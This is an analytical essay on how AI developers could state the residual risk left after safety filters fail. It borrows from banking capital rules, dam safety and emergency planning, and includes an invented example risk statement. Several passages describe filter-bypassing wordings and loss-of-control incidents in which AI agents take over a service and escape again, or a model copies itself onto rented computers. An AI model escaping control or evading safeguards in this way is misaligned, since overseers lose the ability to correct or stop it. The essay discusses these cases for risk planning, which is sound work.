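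Suppose a bank sells insurance against an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening and would require a $500 million payout. The value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because the bank pays nothing in 99.5% of cases. If value at risk determines how much capital the bank must hold, it needs no extra capital to sell the insurance. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, is $250 million, because the bank pays out in half of those outcomes.

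The Basel Committee proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in 2012 and announced the new rules in 2016. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. If losses follow a bell curve, it is almost the same as value at risk at 99% (2.34 standard deviations, against 2.33), so the change matters mainly for banks whose worst losses are far larger than a bell curve would predict.

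An AI developer judged by a refusal rate has an incentive like the bank's. It can put a stronger model behind an equally good filter, and the published rate will stay the same even though each failure does more harm.

### Preventing a disaster and recovering from one

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the chance of an AI disaster from the chance of recovering from it. They are concerned with permanent losses: human extinction, a collapse that civilisation can't reverse, or people losing their influence over the future for good. In words, their formula is

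chance of permanent loss = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that people don't recover from it) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe.

The last term covers, for example, a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI until nobody can take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula, so it is a way to account for risk, not a forecast. They do use it to show how a figure for the harm after a failure can mislead. In their invented example, a safeguard prevents 150 catastrophes that people would have recovered from and two that they wouldn't have.

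| | Catastrophes in 10,000 possible futures | Catastrophes with no recovery | Chance of no recovery after a catastrophe | Overall chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.10% |
| With the safeguard | 48 | 8 | 17% | 0.08% |

The safeguard is plainly worth having, even though any catastrophe that still happens is three times as likely to be permanent. Loss given failure can rise for the same reason, when a safeguard prevents mostly mild failures. Anyone who publishes loss given failure should therefore put the chance of each failure beside it. Expected shortfall doesn't have this problem because it always averages over the same share of outcomes, so a safeguard that lowers some losses and raises none can't increase it.

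### What a fuller statement would cover

A developer would start by listing the ways its safeguard can fail. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers asks what loads a levee could face, how it would perform under each, and what would follow if it performed badly. The Corps's four flood scenarios have rough counterparts for an AI filter. A user may find wording that gets past the filter in the kind of attack it was built to stop. An attacker may be more skilled than anyone who tested it. Staff may leave it switched off. Or the filter may work as designed and still let through answers that look harmless individually but are dangerous together.

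For each kind of failure, the developer would give the loss as a range. Dam engineers use charts with the number of deaths along the bottom and the yearly probability up the side. An f-N chart has a point for each way the dam could fail, which separates rare, terrible failures from common, mild ones, while an F-N chart has a curve showing the chance of N or more deaths. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety Risk Management* include examples of both from American and Australian agencies. For an AI system, the bottom of the chart could count dollars or hacked computers instead of deaths.

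The range needs a baseline, like the dam modeller's run with no dam. A developer could estimate the harm to expect if it released the model with no safeguard, and if it didn't release the model at all. The no-release estimate is harder because it depends on what other companies offer. The developer could give two, one assuming that attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere and one assuming that they can't.

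Warning time often decides who survives a flood, and the speed of an AI failure similarly matters relative to how long people take to respond. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay about losing control of AI that borrows its title from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, divides a response into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. When an alert reached OpenAI's staff in June 2026, they managed the first two steps but failed at deciding, so a published "time to detection" would have made their response look good. Developers could time all four steps in exercises and report the slowest result along with the typical one.

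The statement should also say which other protections would still work. The Basel Committee decided to limit how much credit banks get for diversifying, because investments that normally move separately can all fall together in a crisis. AI developers could be equally cautious about counting layers of protection, and name what each pair of layers has in common, such as a model, a network or a team. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. Pumps that drain a flooded city have this weakness if they stand on low ground, and so would an off switch that staff could reach only through a service that AI agents had taken over.

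Reversible harms take very different amounts of time to undo. Under their old rules, banks assumed that they could sell or hedge anything they traded within ten days. In the 2008 financial crisis they often couldn't, so the Basel Committee proposed five time categories, ranging from ten days to a year. A developer could sort AI harms by how long they take to undo. Closing an account takes minutes, and changing stolen passwords may take days. Fixing a flaw on every computer that has it can take months. A last category would hold permanent harms, such as deaths and stolen models.

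Like a dam's emergency plan, the statement would say who acts and whom they tell. It would name the person, or at least the job, with authority to stop a model without asking permission, and would set a time limit for telling likely victims. Some of these responsibilities lie outside the company. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model.

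A statement of residual risk can become wrong even if the safeguard doesn't change. According to the *Emergency Preparedness Guidelines for Levees*, many American levees built to protect crops now have houses behind them. The harm from an AI filter's failure can grow in the same way when its developer puts a stronger model behind it, gives the model new tools or signs up many more customers. Safety cases go out of date too, and Feakins and colleagues cite a critic who called the neglected ones "shelf-ware". A developer could avoid relying on an outdated statement by listing the changes that would cancel it and adding an expiry date in case one is missed.

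### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a model that can write software, with a filter that blocks help with breaking into computers. Everything in this example is invented. The company's short statement reads:

> Our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with hacking.

Its full statement begins with a table.

| Kind of failure | How often | Loss each time | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
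| One user finds a wording that gets past the filter | 200 times a year | $0 to $1 million, average $10,000 | $2 million |
| Someone publishes a wording that works for everyone | Once a year | $1 million to $50 million, average $8 million | $8 million |
| Staff leave the filter off for one group of customers | Once in 5 years | $0 to $20 million, average $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Someone steals the model and runs it with no filter | Once in 100 years (a guess) | $100 million to over $1 billion, average perhaps $500 million | $5 million |

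It continues:

> We estimate that this model would have caused losses of $400 million a year without the filter, and that attackers using older models would have caused losses of $6 million a year if we had not released it. A user who gets past the filter has an answer within seconds, but usually needs at least a day to break into anything. In our exercises, staff typically took five hours to notice that someone had published a wording that gets past the filter, and the slowest team took four days. Limits on how much each account can use the model would still work if the filter failed. Our monitoring might not, because it runs on the same model as the filter and missed half of the wordings that the filter missed. We can close an account in minutes and block a known wording within a day, but we cannot take back an answer or switch off a stolen copy. The engineer on duty can stop all hacking-related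 answers without asking anyone. If we believe that somebody is attacking an organisation with our model, we will tell that organisation and the national cybersecurity agency within 12 hours. This statement expires on 1 March, or sooner if we change the model, give it new tools, or take more than two days to block a published wording.

The 99% in the short statement mainly affects the top row of the table, which accounts for $2 million of the $15.6 million in average yearly losses. Raising it to 99.5% might halve the losses in that row, saving $1 million a year. If the harm from a published wording grows with the time it goes unblocked, halving that time would save about $4 million, so the company should probably assign its next engineer to response rather than the filter.

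The full statement is also less favorable to the company. The filter prevents most of the harm the model could do, but releasing the model still adds $9.6 million a year to the harm attackers would have done anyway. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the model helps its other users, including people who defend computer systems. Nearly a third of the total depends on the company's guess about the chance of theft. If the true chance were 1 in 20 a year instead of 1 in 100, the total would more than double, to $35.6 million.

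The company could correctly report an average loss given failure of $78,000 across its 201 or so failures a year, but that average would not describe any of the four rows.

### Making a failure smaller

A developer can limit the loss from a failure without knowing how the failure will happen. The simplest way is to give the system narrow permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest letting it read records but not change them, or letting it recommend an action that somebody else has to carry out.

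Permissions can also cap the loss. Suppose an AI agent can pay invoices of up to $1,000 each and no more than 20 a day, and staff check the accounts every three days. The most it can pay out wrongly before someone notices is $1,000 × 20 × 3, or $60,000. That holds whether a customer has tricked the agent, a thief has taken over the account or the agent has gone wrong by itself. The cap holds only if the software that enforces it works and the agent can't tamper with it. It also doesn't cover indirect harm, such as a manager acting on the agent's bad advice. Requiring a person's approval helps less if that person approves everything.

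Staged access means releasing a model to a small group and then to larger ones. A dam owner can similarly fill a new reservoir in steps, watching for leaks at each level. If a fault shows up early, few people have been exposed to it. But small groups often miss rare faults. A failure that one user in 10,000 would set off has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 1,000 users. It is almost certain to appear among 100,000 users, but by then the model is widely available. Staged access therefore works best against common faults, and the later stages still need some other limit on the harm.

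Shutdown works when people can find the system causing the trouble, reach it in time and turn it off without creating a bigger hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki think these conditions often hold for a single model on known computers. They are harder to meet when several systems feed one another, or when other people have already acted on the model's output.

Dependence is a further obstacle to switching off a faulty AI system, because a hospital or bank that has no other way of working will resist. Officials at Birds Point faced a similar difficulty in 2011, when opening the floodway meant ruining farms. Returning to an earlier version of the model, known as rollback, makes the decision easier, but only if the developer has kept that version ready and customers' software still works with it.

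In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment. He argues that lifting containment without neutralisation brings back the original situation. OpenAI's July incident fits this well, because rebuilding the service its agents had taken over didn't stop them from getting out again.

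### Plans for an AI emergency

Some failures would be too large for a company to handle alone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) looked at whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. It suggested working out what officials would need to know, such as where the largest AI data centres are, and what they would need to be able to do, such as shut one down quickly.

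China already has a four-stage system for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the standards body TC260 has adopted a framework of this kind for AI emergencies. The paper proposes that the first two stages could include tests for dangerous abilities, with safety measures that developers have planned in advance for each result.

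Gruetzemacher's plan gives the most detail on what to switch off. It covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly, and it distinguishes an AI system that works against people from an accident, such as many systems interacting faster than anyone can follow.

| Severity | If an AI system is working against people | If people have lost control by accident |
|---|---|---|
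| Class 0 | Watch it more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, points where a person must approve |
| Class 1 | Shut down parts of the network, cut off its computing power, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shut down power and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent a worse outcome | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

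He compares the measures for accidents to the automatic halts in trading when a stock market falls too fast. These measures act without waiting for a decision and are easy to reset, so he thinks governments and companies could install them now. The measures against a hostile system would need authorisation at the highest level.

The Class 2 measures show why the size of the response matters as well as the size of the failure. A long power cut could itself kill a great many people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen power grids and supplies of food and medicine beforehand, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

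His plan doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm that it was real. He argues that a response should still work when detection is poor, and that catastrophic incidents may be easier to spot than small ones. The 2026 break-ins give some reason for doubt, because they were discovered slowly even though OpenAI and Anthropic both had the transcripts.

Mengesha and colleagues asked which abilities a government would need to deal with four kinds of threat: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They aimed for eight scenarios per threat, differing as much as possible, and assessed the abilities needed in each. Two abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that would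 stop the crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32%.

In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 abilities on their list. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the response. Each ability received at most two ratings, which came from the team itself instead of a panel of experts, and the team says it treats the rankings as tentative.

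### When nobody can estimate the harm

One partly valid objection is that nobody can estimate how bad an AI failure would be. Suppose 99 of every 100 System B failures cost $12 million and one costs about $49 billion, which produces its average loss of $500 million. Someone who has watched ten failures has a 90% chance of having seen only $12 million losses, and would then conclude that System B is as mild as System A. A developer with a short record of small incidents is in the same position.

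But a developer that can't estimate the average can often estimate a ceiling, as with the agent that pays invoices. It can also publish the uncertainty, for example by writing "between $12 million and $50 billion, and we can't narrow it down." That would embarrass the developer, but customers and regulators would learn a great deal from it.

The Basel Committee's banking rules set a separate and stricter capital requirement for risks that nobody can model well, so a bank gains nothing by claiming ignorance. An AI regulator could similarly require tighter access or more monitoring when a developer can't put any limit on the loss.

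Emergency planners also don't need a probability to get started. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. The national risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials think less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it is easier to say what a government would have to do in a given scenario than how likely the scenario is. They are probably right, though a government with limited money eventually has to choose among scenarios, and that choice depends partly on likelihood.

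### Helping attackers and alarming everyone else

People might learn how to defeat a safeguard from a statement that describes how it fails. Dam owners address this concern by restricting access to their full emergency plans and leaving the technical details out of the public version.

The same division would work for most of the invented statement. Its range of losses, the harm that can't be undone, the promise to warn victims and the expiry date would be of little use to an attacker. The wordings that still get past the safeguards clearly belong in the restricted version. Detection times are a harder case, because an attacker who knows that staff take five hours to notice will try to finish sooner. A developer could publish a rough figure, such as "within a day", and give the exact one to regulators.

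*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a paper on a method for finding how a system could cause harm, proposes that developers share the scenarios they find with government bodies, which could use them to write response plans and run exercises. The drawback of secrecy, as with dams, is that people who can't see the restricted version have to trust that it exists and that somebody competent has read it. Outside assessors could at least confirm publicly that the public and restricted versions agree.

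Frank statements may also frighten people, but American flood agencies decided some time ago to make them anyway. FEMA's *Levee Risk and Mitigation* (2020), a leaflet for local officials, states that "all levees have residual risk" however strong, tall or well maintained they are, and that levees sometimes fail to perform as expected.

The National Dam Safety Program's *Risk Communication for Dams* advises owners to discuss a dam's benefits along with its risks, compare those risks with others, admit uncertainty and concentrate on what people should do. It also advises them to start communicating before anything goes wrong. The advice about action may be the most useful for AI, because a warning that gives people nothing to do is more likely just to scare them. A company that reads the invented statement can install security updates sooner and make sure the developer has a working phone number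 for its security staff.

People may still not understand such a statement. The National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) found that the risk that remains behind a levee is harder to explain than ordinary flood risk, and that people's response depends heavily on whether they trust the source. An AI company that has spent years calling its product safe may therefore not be the best one to explain the remaining risk.

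Liability is a more serious worry. If a company publishes an estimate that a failure could cost $50 million, and such a failure happens, the victims' lawyers will quote the estimate to show that the company knew of the risk. Its internal documents would probably show the same thing, and a clear warning might help its defence, but a cautious lawyer will still recommend vague wording. California's fines for breaking a published safety framework already give companies a reason to be vague. A law could encourage specific estimates by penalising companies that leave out a required part of the statement, but not those whose honest estimates turn out to be wrong.
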